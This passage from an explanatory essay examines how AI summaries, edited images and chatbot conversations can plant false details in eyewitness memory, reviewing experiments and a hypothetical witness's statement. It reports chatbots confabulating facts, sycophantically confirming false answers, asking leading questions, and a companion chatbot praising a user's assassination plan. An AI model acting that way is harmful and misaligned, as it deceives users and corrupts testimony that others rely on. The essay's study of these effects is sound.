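The percentages in the table combine memory with luck, because a person who has forgotten the source still has to pick an answer. To separate the two, Zindulka and colleagues fitted a *multinomial processing tree*, a statistical model that breaks each answer into steps and estimates the probability of each step. For ideas, the model has three probabilities that matter here:

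- *d* = 0.86, the probability that a person recognises the item as something they worked on;
- *s* = 0.39, the probability that a person who recognises it also remembers the source of the idea;
- *β* = 0.43, the probability that a person who has forgotten the source guesses "with AI".

Suppose that participants see sentences based on 1,000 ideas from the chatbot. They recognise 860 and fail to recognise 140. They remember the source of 335 of the 860, which leaves 525 to guess. They guess "with AI" for 226 of these and are right by luck. They guess "on my own" for the other 299. The probability that a person claims one of the chatbot's ideas is therefore

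*d* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *β*) = 0.86 × 0.61 × 0.57 ≈ 0.30.

In total they give 561 right answers, and 226 of those, or two in five, are lucky guesses.

People remembered the source of the wording much better (*s* = 0.62), and when they had forgotten it, they tended to guess that the chatbot was involved (*β* = 0.60). With these figures, they would claim as their own only about 131 of 1,000 sentences written with the chatbot. The team suggests that an idea feels like one's own because it has little sensory detail, while a fluent sentence seems more like something from outside. Carol could therefore know that a chatbot had polished her paragraph and still believe that all the ideas in it were hers.

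The model uses a single set of averages for all four ways of working, so it cannot explain why accuracy ranged from 38% to 92%. The 30% figure averages very different situations, and the risk was clearly greater when people reworded the chatbot's ideas themselves.

The bigger limitation for testimony is that Zindulka and colleagues' participants did not witness anything. They were tested on who had produced an idea or a sentence. A participant who claims the chatbot's idea about plastic waste is wrong about who thought of it, whereas Carol is wrong about what was in a shop. Her task could be easier, because people usually remember more sensory detail from things they see than from things they read or think of. It could also be harder, because the gun was mixed in with a hoodie and a pocket that she really had seen.

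The team also did not compare the chatbot with a human partner. Earlier researchers found that people unknowingly claim each other's ideas after brainstorming together, so the memory gap may have little to do with AI itself. Participants pasted the chatbot's ideas without typing or arguing, which probably gave them less to remember than a real conversation would. Zindulka and colleagues suspect that summarising and paraphrasing, which are closer to what Carol asked for, make the sources even harder to tell apart, but they have not tested this.

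### When memory, belief and report come apart

A memory, a belief and a report can each occur without the other two. People can keep a memory after they have stopped believing it, which psychologists call a *nonbelieved memory*. Johnson and Mitchell give the example of someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, and then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. The person concludes that the conversation didn't happen, but may still remember it as vividly as before. Similarly, if the detective shows Carol security footage of the robber pulling a phone from his pocket, she may accept at once that there was no gun and still see one whenever she thinks about the robbery. A researcher would then record a successful correction if they asked her what happened, but not if they asked what she can picture.

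Belief without memory is far more common. People know their date of birth, for example, without remembering being born. *Who Said What?* notes that a person can know about something "without remembering the event that provided the knowledge". Researchers often ask participants whether they *remember* an item or merely *know* it. Carol might have no image of a gun but still be sure that the man was armed, because it is in her notes and she has told her sister so.

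*The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance* reviews evidence that people seem to store most of their beliefs without a source and work one out later if they need it. If someone asks Carol how she knows about the gun, the obvious answer is that she saw it, because she was standing in the queue when the robbery happened. A detective who asks about the source too casually could therefore turn a vague belief into a claim to have seen something.

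A person can also report a detail without remembering or believing it. If the detective asks, "And he had a gun in his pocket?", Carol might say yes because she is tired and he sounds as if he already knows. Belli and colleagues mention that participants in experiments can similarly give the answers they think the experimenter wants. Lindsay's 1990 test largely rules this out, because he had told participants that the suggested answers were wrong, so anyone trying to please him would have avoided them.

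A witness who reports a detail only to please the detective may still repeat it when someone else asks an open question a week later, because agreeing can itself affect memory. This seems to have happened to the volunteers whose answers Stille and colleagues secretly altered. Carol may also reread her signed statement before a trial.

Asking her to describe the gun would help tell these cases apart. If she pictures it, she may mention a hard outline under grey cotton. If she only believes in it, she probably won't be able to say what it looked like. If she was just being agreeable, she may take it back. None of these answers is conclusive, because a person pressed for a description can imagine one, and would then have an image of a gun that she didn't have before.

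## False details in AI summaries and images

In the classic experiments, researchers wrote the misleading questions and descriptions themselves. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) used AI-generated summaries instead in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. They first counted the errors two AI models made when describing a short film of a road accident, then tested how a wrong detail in such a summary affects people who have watched the film.

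### Errors in AI summaries

The team used two 25-second animated clips made in *Grand Theft Auto*, the game Wiechert and colleagues also used for their accident. In both clips, a red car approaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and meets the driver. The clips are almost identical, except that one has a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each described each clip five times, producing 20 summaries. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the prompt asked for a factual and neutral account of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts.

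All 20 summaries contained errors, with between seven and 21 in each. On average, they left out 51.6%, or about ten, of the 19 central details the researchers had listed in advance. Nineteen did not mention the car hitting the pedestrian. Thirteen got at least one central detail wrong, and 12 added something that was not in the clip, such as an extra pedestrian or vehicle. In one summary, the pedestrian never stepped into the road.

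These figures are not a general error rate, because the 20 summaries describe practically the same event and a single weakness could explain all 19 missing collisions. AI models usually process a film as a series of still images taken at intervals, so they can miss a brief impact that happens between two images, though the pedestrian's fall should have been a clue. The 300-word minimum probably encouraged padding, since little happens in the clip. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model from 2025, and both companies now offer stronger ones.

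Carol's chatbot had an easier task because it worked from text. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the original scientific texts. For example, a model might turn a finding about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general, or into advice for doctors. Changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" also counted, because the past tense limits the claim to the people in the study.

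Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries contained one when the researchers simply asked for a summary and when they also told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
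| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely with every model here except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but people who use a chatbot through its app usually can't change this setting. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. This is a ratio of odds, so it does not mean that five times as many summaries had one.

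All these models date from March 2025 or earlier. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether a conclusion went further than the original text, not whether the evidence justified it, so a broad conclusion is not necessarily false. The comparison with witnesses is still useful because their notes also contain qualifications. Carol wrote "maybe 30" and "car door?". If the chatbot turned these into "a man of 30" and "I heard a car door", it would make her sound surer than she was, even though it added no new object to the scene.

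Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that AI summaries also change the tone of product reviews. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*, summaries altered the sentiment in about 26% of cases, usually making it more positive. About 10% gave too much weight to the opening lines. The 60% hallucination rate in the headline of Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, which covers the same research, comes from the AI's answers to the team's questions about the products, not from the summaries.

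### Reading a summary of an event one has seen

The fullest news report on the memory experiment is Khusainov's (2026) Russian-language article, *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*. Sim and colleagues recruited 360 American adults online and analysed the answers of 328 who finished and passed the attention checks. Each person watched one of the two clips, then returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. The summary named either the sign the person had seen or the wrong one. Everyone then answered 12 two-choice questions about the original clip.

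Among participants who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. This 39-point gap is close to the 34-point gap that Loftus and colleagues found in 1978 with the same two kinds of sign. SmarterArticles points out that 44.8% is worse than a coin toss, but if about half of the participants read the misleading version, a difference that small from 50% could easily be due to chance.

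The researchers planted the wrong sign deliberately. They chose one of ChatGPT's better summaries and edited it so that the versions differed only where the experiment required. A model's own errors might be less convincing. A yield sign is easy to accept, but someone who saw the pedestrian fall would probably notice a summary in which he never enters the road.

The 39-point difference also overstates the harm, as in 1978, because the accurate summary had just reminded its readers of the right answer. Measuring the harm separately would require a group that read no summary, or a summary that did not mention the sign, and Khusainov describes no such group.

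A rough calculation can suggest how much of the gap is harm. Suppose that people who remember neither the sign in the clip nor the sign in the summary guess, and that half of them guess right. The 83.6% score among readers of the accurate summary then implies that about 67% of them knew the sign from at least one source and 33% guessed. If 33% of the misled readers also guessed, about 16 of their 44.8 points came from lucky guesses. About 28% then answered from their memory of the clip, and 39% from the summary.

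We don't know which sign people choose when they remember both. The table gives the two extreme cases, assuming that remembering one sign does not affect the chance of remembering the other.

| | Everyone who remembers both follows the clip | Everyone who remembers both follows the summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remember the sign from the clip | 28% | 46% |
| Expected score without a summary | 64% | 73% |
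| Harm from the misleading summary | 19 points | 28 points |
| Help from the accurate summary | 19 points | 10 points |

On these assumptions, harm accounts for between half and three-quarters of the gap. That is still a large effect, but it need not involve any loss of memory, as McCloskey and Zaragoza pointed out about two-choice tests. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) therefore goes beyond what the experiment can show when it describes AI summaries as able to "rewrite" memory.

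A misleading summary doesn't always have a measurable effect. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compared people who read a misleading summary of an article they had seen with people who read no summary. Those who read the misleading summary reported only slightly more false memories, a difference that chance could explain, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*.

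Sim and colleagues also tested whether people resist errors better when they know that an AI system wrote the text. They told some participants that the author was an AI system and others that it was a professional transcriber. Among misled readers, 46.3% of those who thought an AI system wrote the text chose the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a person did. Participants' trust in AI and how often they used chatbots made no significant difference either.

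The experiment was too small to support Neuroscience News's conclusion that knowing about the AI author gave no protection at all. With roughly 80 misled readers in each group, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 15 percentage points either way, so a label could have helped some people without producing a significant result. Any help was clearly not enough, since more than half of the misled readers who knew about the AI author still chose the wrong sign. But a label, which tells readers who wrote the text, is weaker than a warning. Chambers and Zaragoza reduced errors by telling people explicitly that they might have been misled.

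### Details that a summary leaves out

Omissions were the most common error in the 20 summaries, but the memory experiment tested a substitution. On another question in the experiment, 96.6% of participants correctly remembered that the accident happened in daylight, although the summaries did not mention the time of day. This suggests that leaving a fact out of a summary does not remove it from memory.

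This is weak evidence, because daylight is visible throughout the clip and most people would assume it anyway. The missing collision is different. A reader might wonder why 300 words about a junction leave out the accident, and a few might begin to doubt that the car hit the pedestrian. But after only a day or two, most would probably still trust what they saw. A summary in which the pedestrian stays off the road is more likely to change what people report, because it gives them another version of events to adopt.

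An omission could affect testimony without changing anyone's memory. Suppose the chatbot had left the car door out of Carol's paragraph. She might not mention it to the detective, because the paragraph reads like a complete account and he has no reason to ask. If he did ask what she heard after the man ran off, she could probably still tell him, so the omission would be easier to correct than the added gun.

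### Edited images and generated videos

If an editing tool removes someone from a photo of a street, the photo shows empty pavement where the person was, whereas a text that leaves the person out needn't imply that nobody was there. Some phones now have tools that remove people or combine the best parts of several shots, so a witness could look back at a photo of an event and see something that never happened.

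Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested this with 200 Americans. Participants looked through 24 photographs for two minutes and then played *Pac-Man* for another two. Depending on their group, they next saw the same photographs, edited photographs, five-second AI videos made from the originals, or AI videos made from the edited photographs. The researchers had used Adobe Photoshop's AI tools to edit 12 of the 24 photographs, for example by adding a military vehicle to one scene and changing a runner's ethnicity in another.

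Finally, participants answered questions about the original photographs, such as whether the bride had been smiling. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory. The table gives results for the 12 photographs they had chosen to edit.

| What participants saw second | Wrong answers | Average confidence in wrong answers |
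| --- | --- | --- |
| The original photographs again | 18.9% | 4.5 |
| AI videos of the originals | 23.7% | 4.4 |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 5.0 |
| AI videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 5.4 |

People who saw videos of the edited photographs gave about twice as many wrong answers as the control group. They were also more confident in those answers, which matters for testimony because a listener may take confidence as a sign of accuracy. But the control group had seen the correct photographs twice, and the second viewing probably helped them, as the accurate summary probably did in Sim and colleagues' experiment. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to that extra viewing rather than to the edits.

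The videos of unedited photographs come closest to a test of AI confabulation. The researchers mostly left the animation to the video generator, so they did not choose what it added or changed. Participants who saw these videos gave slightly more wrong answers than the control group, but the difference was not significant. The experiment found a clear increase in false memories only where people had decided which details to falsify.

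The study also doesn't show whether a label helps. Everyone, including the control group, saw images labelled as enhanced, so Pataranutaporn and colleagues had no unlabelled group for comparison. They had also told participants to expect "filtered" versions of the photographs and to give feedback on the filter. That should have made people alert to changes, although it may have led them to look for altered colours rather than an extra vehicle.

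This experiment had no group that read about the changes, so it cannot show whether pictures and videos, which look like direct evidence, distort memory more than text does. An earlier experiment, *Face/Off* (2023), compared text with *deepfakes*, AI-made videos that put one person's face on another's body. Murphy, Ching and colleagues showed some of their 436 participants deepfake clips from film remakes that do not exist, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith in the lead. Other participants read short descriptions of the same invented remakes. The average rate of false memories was 49%, and the deepfakes did not produce more of them than the descriptions did.

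Deepfakes have improved a lot since then, and remembering that a film exists is different from remembering a crime. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a new medium distorts memory more than an old one. A false sentence on Carol's phone may distort her memory of the robbery as much as a fake video of it would, and she is far more likely to come across the sentence.

### When AI summaries help recall

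AI summaries can also improve what people remember. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) asked 193 Americans to read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919. Some read a ChatGPT summary, and others read a text adapted from a blog post by University of Washington historians. Those who read the ChatGPT summary answered more factual questions correctly.

The team ran a larger study with about 1,900 people, using Wikipedia articles instead of the blog post and adding a second topic, the student protests of the Third World Liberation Front. Readers of the AI summaries again scored better. The advantage remained when readers knew that an AI had written the text, and even when the researchers had slanted the summary politically. It also appeared across levels of income, education and digital literacy.

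The first study gave ChatGPT an advantage, however. Karell and colleagues supplied it with the five test questions and their answers, partly to prevent hallucinations, and told it to write a summary that would let readers answer them. The blog post also contained the answers, because ChatGPT had drawn the questions from it, but the historians had not written it around those five facts. Since both texts were accurate, the results show how well people learn from an AI summary when it is right.

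Their findings are compatible with those of Sim and colleagues. A clear text that helps people take in true details will probably help them take in false ones too. So whether summaries make readers more or less accurate overall depends on how often the summaries are wrong. In the rough calculation for the road sign, an accurate summary raised accuracy by 10 to 19 points and a misleading one lowered it by 19 to 28 points. In the worse case, the two effects would cancel out if about 27% of summaries named the wrong sign. Below that rate, readers would on average be more accurate than people who had read nothing.

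A higher average score helps a student, or someone trying to remember what a meeting decided, but it is less useful to a detective, who needs to know what a witness saw. If a witness names the right sign only because she read it in a summary, her correct answer adds no evidence beyond the summary.

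## False details in conversations with chatbots

Carol only read what the chatbot wrote, but many people would have gone on talking to it. Suppose instead that she describes the robbery and the chatbot asks which pocket the man kept his gun in. She thinks about the pocket and answers that it was his right pocket. The chatbot calls this a useful detail, says the outline of a gun would explain why the cashier gave in so quickly, and mentions the gun again in a closing summary.

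Loftus told The Atlantic, in *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory, whether a person or an AI system does it. Her 1978 question about the stop sign worked this way because it seemed to be about another car. In a conversation, Carol also has to answer, so she has now said in her own words where the gun was, much as Stille and colleagues' volunteers defended answers they had never given. The chatbot's praise gives her a reason to think she was right, and the remark about the outline gives her something to picture. By the end, the gun has come up three times, and in the burglary experiment three exposures to a false detail harmed memory more than one did.

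### An interviewer that confirms wrong answers

The first experiment to test this with a language model was by Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a shop, then had them play *Pac-Man* for a similar time. Each person belonged to one of four groups of 50:

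- The control group answered no questions before the memory test.
- The survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes/no questions, five of them misleading. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.
- A third group answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script, which did not comment on their answers.
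- The last group answered them from a chatbot running on GPT-4, which did comment.

The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot. Everyone then took a memory test, with answers from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"), and took it again a week later. An answer of 5 or more to a question about one of the five false details counted as a false memory.

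| Group | False details reported at once | After a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |
| Generative chatbot ÷ control | 3.4 | 1.8 |

In the immediate results, the chatbot's feedback seems to have mattered more than the chat format. Putting misleading questions on a form added about 11 points to the control rate. Having a chatbot ask them added another five, which could be due to chance. Having it also comment on the answers added almost ten more, a statistically significant difference.

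A week later, the generative chatbot's group reported 1.8 times as many false details as the control group, down from 3.4 times. The chatbot group's rate had barely changed, but the control group's had nearly doubled. The first memory test probably contributed to that increase, because it asked everyone whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo, and a week later the tattoo may have seemed familiar. The chatbot group's rate was now 7.6 percentage points higher than the survey group's, with a margin of error of about nine points, so the experiment doesn't establish that a chatbot does more lasting harm than a badly written survey.

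The 36.4% is a share of false details, not of people. Participants in that group reported an average of 1.82 of the five. MIT Media Lab, where most of the team worked, correctly describes the figure as a share of responses, but the paper sometimes calls it a share of users. Flam, in *AI doesn’t just lie — it can make you believe it*, wrote that about a third of participants remembered the robbers arriving by car. The share of people who reported at least one false detail was much higher. It must have been at least two-thirds to produce an average of 1.82 with a standard deviation of 1.24. The 50 people in the control group reported 27 false details in total, so at most 27 of them (54%) reported any.

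Chan and colleagues also found that average confidence in false memories was about twice as high with the generative chatbot as in the control group (1.02 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 3). But every false memory scored at least 1, so the 0.48 average must include zeros for people who had none. Average confidence may therefore have been higher mostly because more people had false memories, rather than because those who had them were surer.

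The study's biggest limitation as a guide to ordinary chatbot use is that the researchers had told the generative chatbot, GPT-4, to describe an answer as "in line with the evidence" if it was correct or agreed with the planted falsehood. The chatbot could also push back when someone resisted a falsehood. One participant was unsure whether any robber had a tattoo (none did). The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have" and that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. In the memory test, the participant reported having seen one.

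Anyone who thinks the police have records has good reason to defer to them, so some participants may have given these answers without remembering the details. The test asked people what they had seen, but did not make them choose whether the source was the video or the chatbot. In Lindsay and Johnson's study, misled participants did not show the misinformation effect when they had to make that kind of choice.

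The team also looked for people who were especially easy to mislead. People reported more false details if they had less experience of chatbots, more experience of AI in general, or more interest in crime investigations. These results need repeating before anyone relies on them, because they come from a single analysis with 17 predictors, and experience of chatbots must overlap heavily with experience of AI.

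### Falsehoods slipped into a discussion

In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared reading with conversation. Their 180 participants, split into five groups of 36, each read an article about drug development, shoplifting in Britain or elections in Thailand. The control group did nothing more. Two groups read an AI summary of the article, one honest and one misleading. The other two discussed the article with GPT-4o, which was instructed either to stick to the facts or to mix in false details. According to PsyPost, participants were tested on whether each of 15 points had appeared in the original article. Ten had, and the other five were misinformation.

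People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, a blog post about the study, puts their rate of false memories at 2.92 times the control group's. At that ratio, the misled group's rate would be about 15% if the control rate were 5%, and 58% if it were 20%. The study's abstract also reports an increase for the misleading summary, but that increase could be due to chance.

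In one insertion quoted in the blog post, the chatbot was discussing the shoplifting article when it mentioned rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance. It then asked for the participant's view on balancing security and privacy. Like the question about the gun in the right pocket, this question draws attention away from the falsehood, but the participant has to think about the falsehood to reply.

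This may be why the discussion did more harm than the summary, but simpler explanations are possible. A discussion can take longer than reading a summary, and the same false point can come up several times. The participants were also trying to tell one text from another, which is harder than telling a text from a film because the memories are more alike.

The misleading chatbot also made people less sure of their correct memories than those who received honest information. Chan and colleagues found no such loss, with average confidence in true memories between 2.1 and 2.3 out of 3 in all four groups. Perhaps their false details were easier to separate from the rest of the robbery, whereas the invented points in the discussion were on the same subject as the true ones. If a chatbot had this effect on Carol, she might doubt the car door and leave it out of her statement, so the detective would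 lose a true detail as well as gain a false one.

### A chatbot that asks neutral questions

A chatbot can also protect a witness's memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) showed 90 people a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third of them gave a short account to a chatbot called ChatCharlie, a third gave one to a human interviewer, and the rest gave none. A week later, a human interviewer questioned everyone in depth.

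ChatCharlie asked a series of questions based on police guidance for England and Wales and stored the answers. The questions contained no planted falsehoods. Dando and Adam mention an AI version as a future possibility, so ChatCharlie presumably did not generate its own text and had little opportunity to confabulate.

| Early account | Correct details a week later | Errors | Details not in the film | Accuracy |
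| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 88.9% |
| To a person | 52.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 85.2% |

People who had talked to ChatCharlie recalled almost 50% more correct details than those who had given no early account. They made only slightly more errors, so their accuracy was also higher. This is probably because recalling an event soon afterwards strengthens the memory of it. The human interviewer produced about the same benefit, and the researchers cite similar results for a written form that witnesses fill in themselves, so the improvement comes from early recall rather than from the chatbot.

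The paper's text and table are inconsistent about invented details. According to the text, both groups that gave early accounts reported fewer of them than the control group, but in the table, reproduced above, the control group reported the fewest. The accuracy percentages fit the table better. Early recall therefore probably helped people remember more of the film without making them less likely to invent details.

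Chan and colleagues' scripted chatbot also asked a series of questions about a robbery and made no comment on the answers. The important difference is that five of its 25 questions contained something false. A chatbot that improvises its questions could resemble either one, depending on whether those questions presuppose something false.

### Agreement that nobody asked for

Language models tend to agree with their users, sometimes at the expense of the truth, which researchers call *sycophancy*. A public chatbot could therefore confirm a false memory of a robbery, even though no developer would tell it to. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reviews several attempts to measure sycophancy. In tests by Wang and colleagues, when a user stated a wrong answer as their opinion, models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from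 46.6% to 95.1% across seven families of models. Fanous and colleagues found that models abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

These rates come from testing models from 2025 or earlier on questions with a right answer. As *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) points out, the usual method is to get a model's answer first and then see whether user pressure changes it. This method does not work well for conversations about personal experience. Carol's chatbot has no initial answer about the man's pocket for her to change, so it has even less basis for rejecting her suggestion.

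Other findings suggest that chatbots are likely to be sycophantic when talking with a witness. According to the review in *Sweet Talkers* (2026), even weakly expressed beliefs can sway a model. Models also give in more often when a user's challenge reads as conversation rather than as an evaluation task, and training a model to be warm and empathetic makes it more sycophantic. Someone shaken after a robbery who says "I think he might have had a gun" is expressing a weak belief in informal conversation, and many people would choose a warm chatbot to talk to.

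Chan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy helps to explain their results, but it matches only part of what their chatbot did. A sycophantic model might confirm a wrong answer, but it would also have agreed with the participant who doubted the tattoo. Sycophancy tends to strengthen whatever the witness already leans towards, true or false, so it can reinforce a falsehood only after one has been introduced, such as by the witness's own guess or an earlier confabulation she has accepted.

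Batista and Griffiths show mathematically why this can make people more certain without making them more accurate. They imagine a user who reasons perfectly but mistakes the chatbot's replies for independent evidence. If the chatbot bases its replies on the user's hypothesis *h*, then on average

expected belief in *h* after a reply = belief in *h* before it.

Suppose 100 witnesses each think it 60% likely that a robber had a gun. When they talk to the chatbot, about 60 suggest that he did and 40 that he didn't, and each gets replies that agree with what they suggested. After enough replies, the 60 are almost certain he had a gun and the 40 are almost certain he didn't. The average belief is still 60%, so the witnesses have become more certain without learning anything as a group.

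In one experiment, 557 people saw the number sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 what they thought the rule was and how sure they were, then received another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by two" and then saw 8-10-12 would feel confirmed without getting closer to the rule.

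An ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one that researchers had told to confirm people's guesses. With the confirming chatbot, 8.4% of people found the rule, compared with 5.9% when the chatbot had no instructions about which sequences to give. Confidence rose by about the same amount in both groups. When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule.

This is good evidence that confirming feedback can arise without anyone planning it. It is weaker evidence about memory, because the participants were reasoning about a rule and had no event to remember. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 with newer models, and sycophancy can vary between versions. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

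### Witness statements written with an ordinary chatbot

In the experiment closest to Carol's situation, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) let the chatbot make its own mistakes. For *Tell Me What I Missed*, they showed 28 people a silent 36-second security video from a convenience store. A person in a helmet comes in, people collapse and a yellow liquid spills across the floor, but it is hard to tell exactly what happened. After 15 minutes, the participants used GPT-4 to help them write a witness statement. Thirteen used the ordinary version. The other 15 used a version instructed to ask open questions and avoid leading ones, based on a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses.

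The ordinary version added details that were not in the video. Participants noticed some of these, such as sounds and a fire. They were much less sure when it got the colour of someone's clothes or the number of people wrong, and tended to blame their own memory for the uncertainty. One said of details that GPT-4 might have added, "I just didn't know how to correct it". *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports the same pattern among people who evaluated chatbots' answers. They became worse at spotting errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible.

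GPT-4 also generated suggestive questions, including one to a participant about whether an accomplice had been acting as a lookout. This is milder than Chan and colleagues' question about the car because it does not assume that there was an accomplice, but it still gives the witness the idea of one.

Even the guided version could seem to confirm what people told it. One participant assumed a statement was right because "it didn't say I was wrong after I said it". Another participant in the guided group later talked about someone kicking away the "shooter's" gun, although the video shows no clearly visible weapon. Zhou and colleagues' results do not establish whether the gun came from GPT-4, from something the participant glimpsed or from an inference about what must have happened.

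An hour after writing their statements, participants answered 50 factual questions about the video. Both groups averaged 24.2 correct answers. This doesn't show that GPT-4's errors were harmless, because no group wrote a statement without it. With so few participants, the comparison could also have missed a difference of about three questions between the groups. The team did not track individual errors from the chat to the memory test, so it is not known how many of the wrong clothes or extra people participants later remembered.

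People who used the ordinary version judged the intruder more harshly, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that this version amplified users' biases. But only one of the four measures of opinion, this one, differed between the groups. Even if the two versions had the same effect, at least one of four independent measures would show a difference this large about one time in six.

In interviews, some participants said they had GPT-4 write the whole statement, while others first wrote down everything they remembered and used GPT-4 only to fix their English. One person in the second group reasoned that they should rely on their own memory for the important facts because GPT-4 had not watched the video. That person avoided the mistake, described by Batista and Griffiths, of treating a chatbot's replies as evidence about an event it knows nothing about.

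Planted errors therefore seem a fair substitute for the plausible errors that chatbots make, such as a wrong colour or an extra person, but not for the obvious ones that witnesses reject. In Chan and colleagues' study, a supposed police chatbot also gave participants five misleading details in one conversation and confirmed them. The 36.4% they found is for false details that came with a leading question, confirmation and apparent authority, and nobody knows how often ordinary chats combine all three.

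### Memories that a user and a chatbot make together

All these experiments fit the view Osler objects to, that errors pass from a chatbot to a person. Her own examples are of people who rely on a chatbot over a long time. She starts from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers's example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook because he can't remember them. Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his memory because he carries it everywhere and trusts it completely.

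Osler replaces Otto's notebook with a chatbot that stores past conversations. When Otto asks it to list his favourite places in New York, it includes a museum that does not exist. If the chatbot also generates a photo of him standing outside the museum, he may come to remember having been there. Osler holds that the false memory belongs to the whole process of remembering, which includes Otto and the chatbot.

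In her other main case, the false belief starts with the user. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had told a companion chatbot called Sarai that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed and that his plan was "very wise". A later assessment concluded that he was psychotic at the time. Osler argues that Sarai was more than a planning tool for him because it seemed to share his version of reality. People often check their own perceptions against someone else's, such as by asking a partner if they can hear a ringing noise too. A chatbot can seem to provide that check even though it takes the user's account as its starting point.

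Two studies of real chat logs offer some support. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed conversations from 19 people who had had serious delusional episodes and found that the user and the chatbot each influenced what the other later wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot to play a prophet and help write mystical texts, and who eventually identified the chatbot as a being from those texts. But the 19 people had submitted their logs to a study of harm from chatbots, so they are not typical users, and the order of messages is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be. Both studies also concern beliefs much stranger than a false detail such as a gun in a robber's pocket.

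A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the memory is in Otto's head and the chatbot only caused it. Osler replies that her practical point holds whichever theory is right, because a long exchange can change how people see themselves and their past. That seems correct, but it also means none of these cases can show that the memory extends beyond Otto. The sceptic's description is more useful for testimony, because a detective needs to know which details came from the shop and which came from the chat. If Carol still has the chat log, the detective can use it to check who mentioned the gun first.

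Another objection is that companies will fix the problem by making chatbots more accurate and less sycophantic. Osler doubts that they will want to discourage personal conversations, since these build the trust that keeps people coming back. Companies do sometimes act against excessive agreement, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its 2025 update. Osler's other reason is harder to answer, because even a chatbot that is good at checking public facts usually has no way to check what users tell it about their own lives. A better chatbot might ask Carol what she could see of the man's hand, but it still could not tell her what was in his pocket.

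## What a contaminated memory does to testimony

Carol's signed statement is *contaminated testimony*, a witness's account that contains details from a source other than the witness's own experience. She saw the hoodie and heard the shouting in the shop, but the gun came from the chatbot. The statement presents all three as things she saw or heard.

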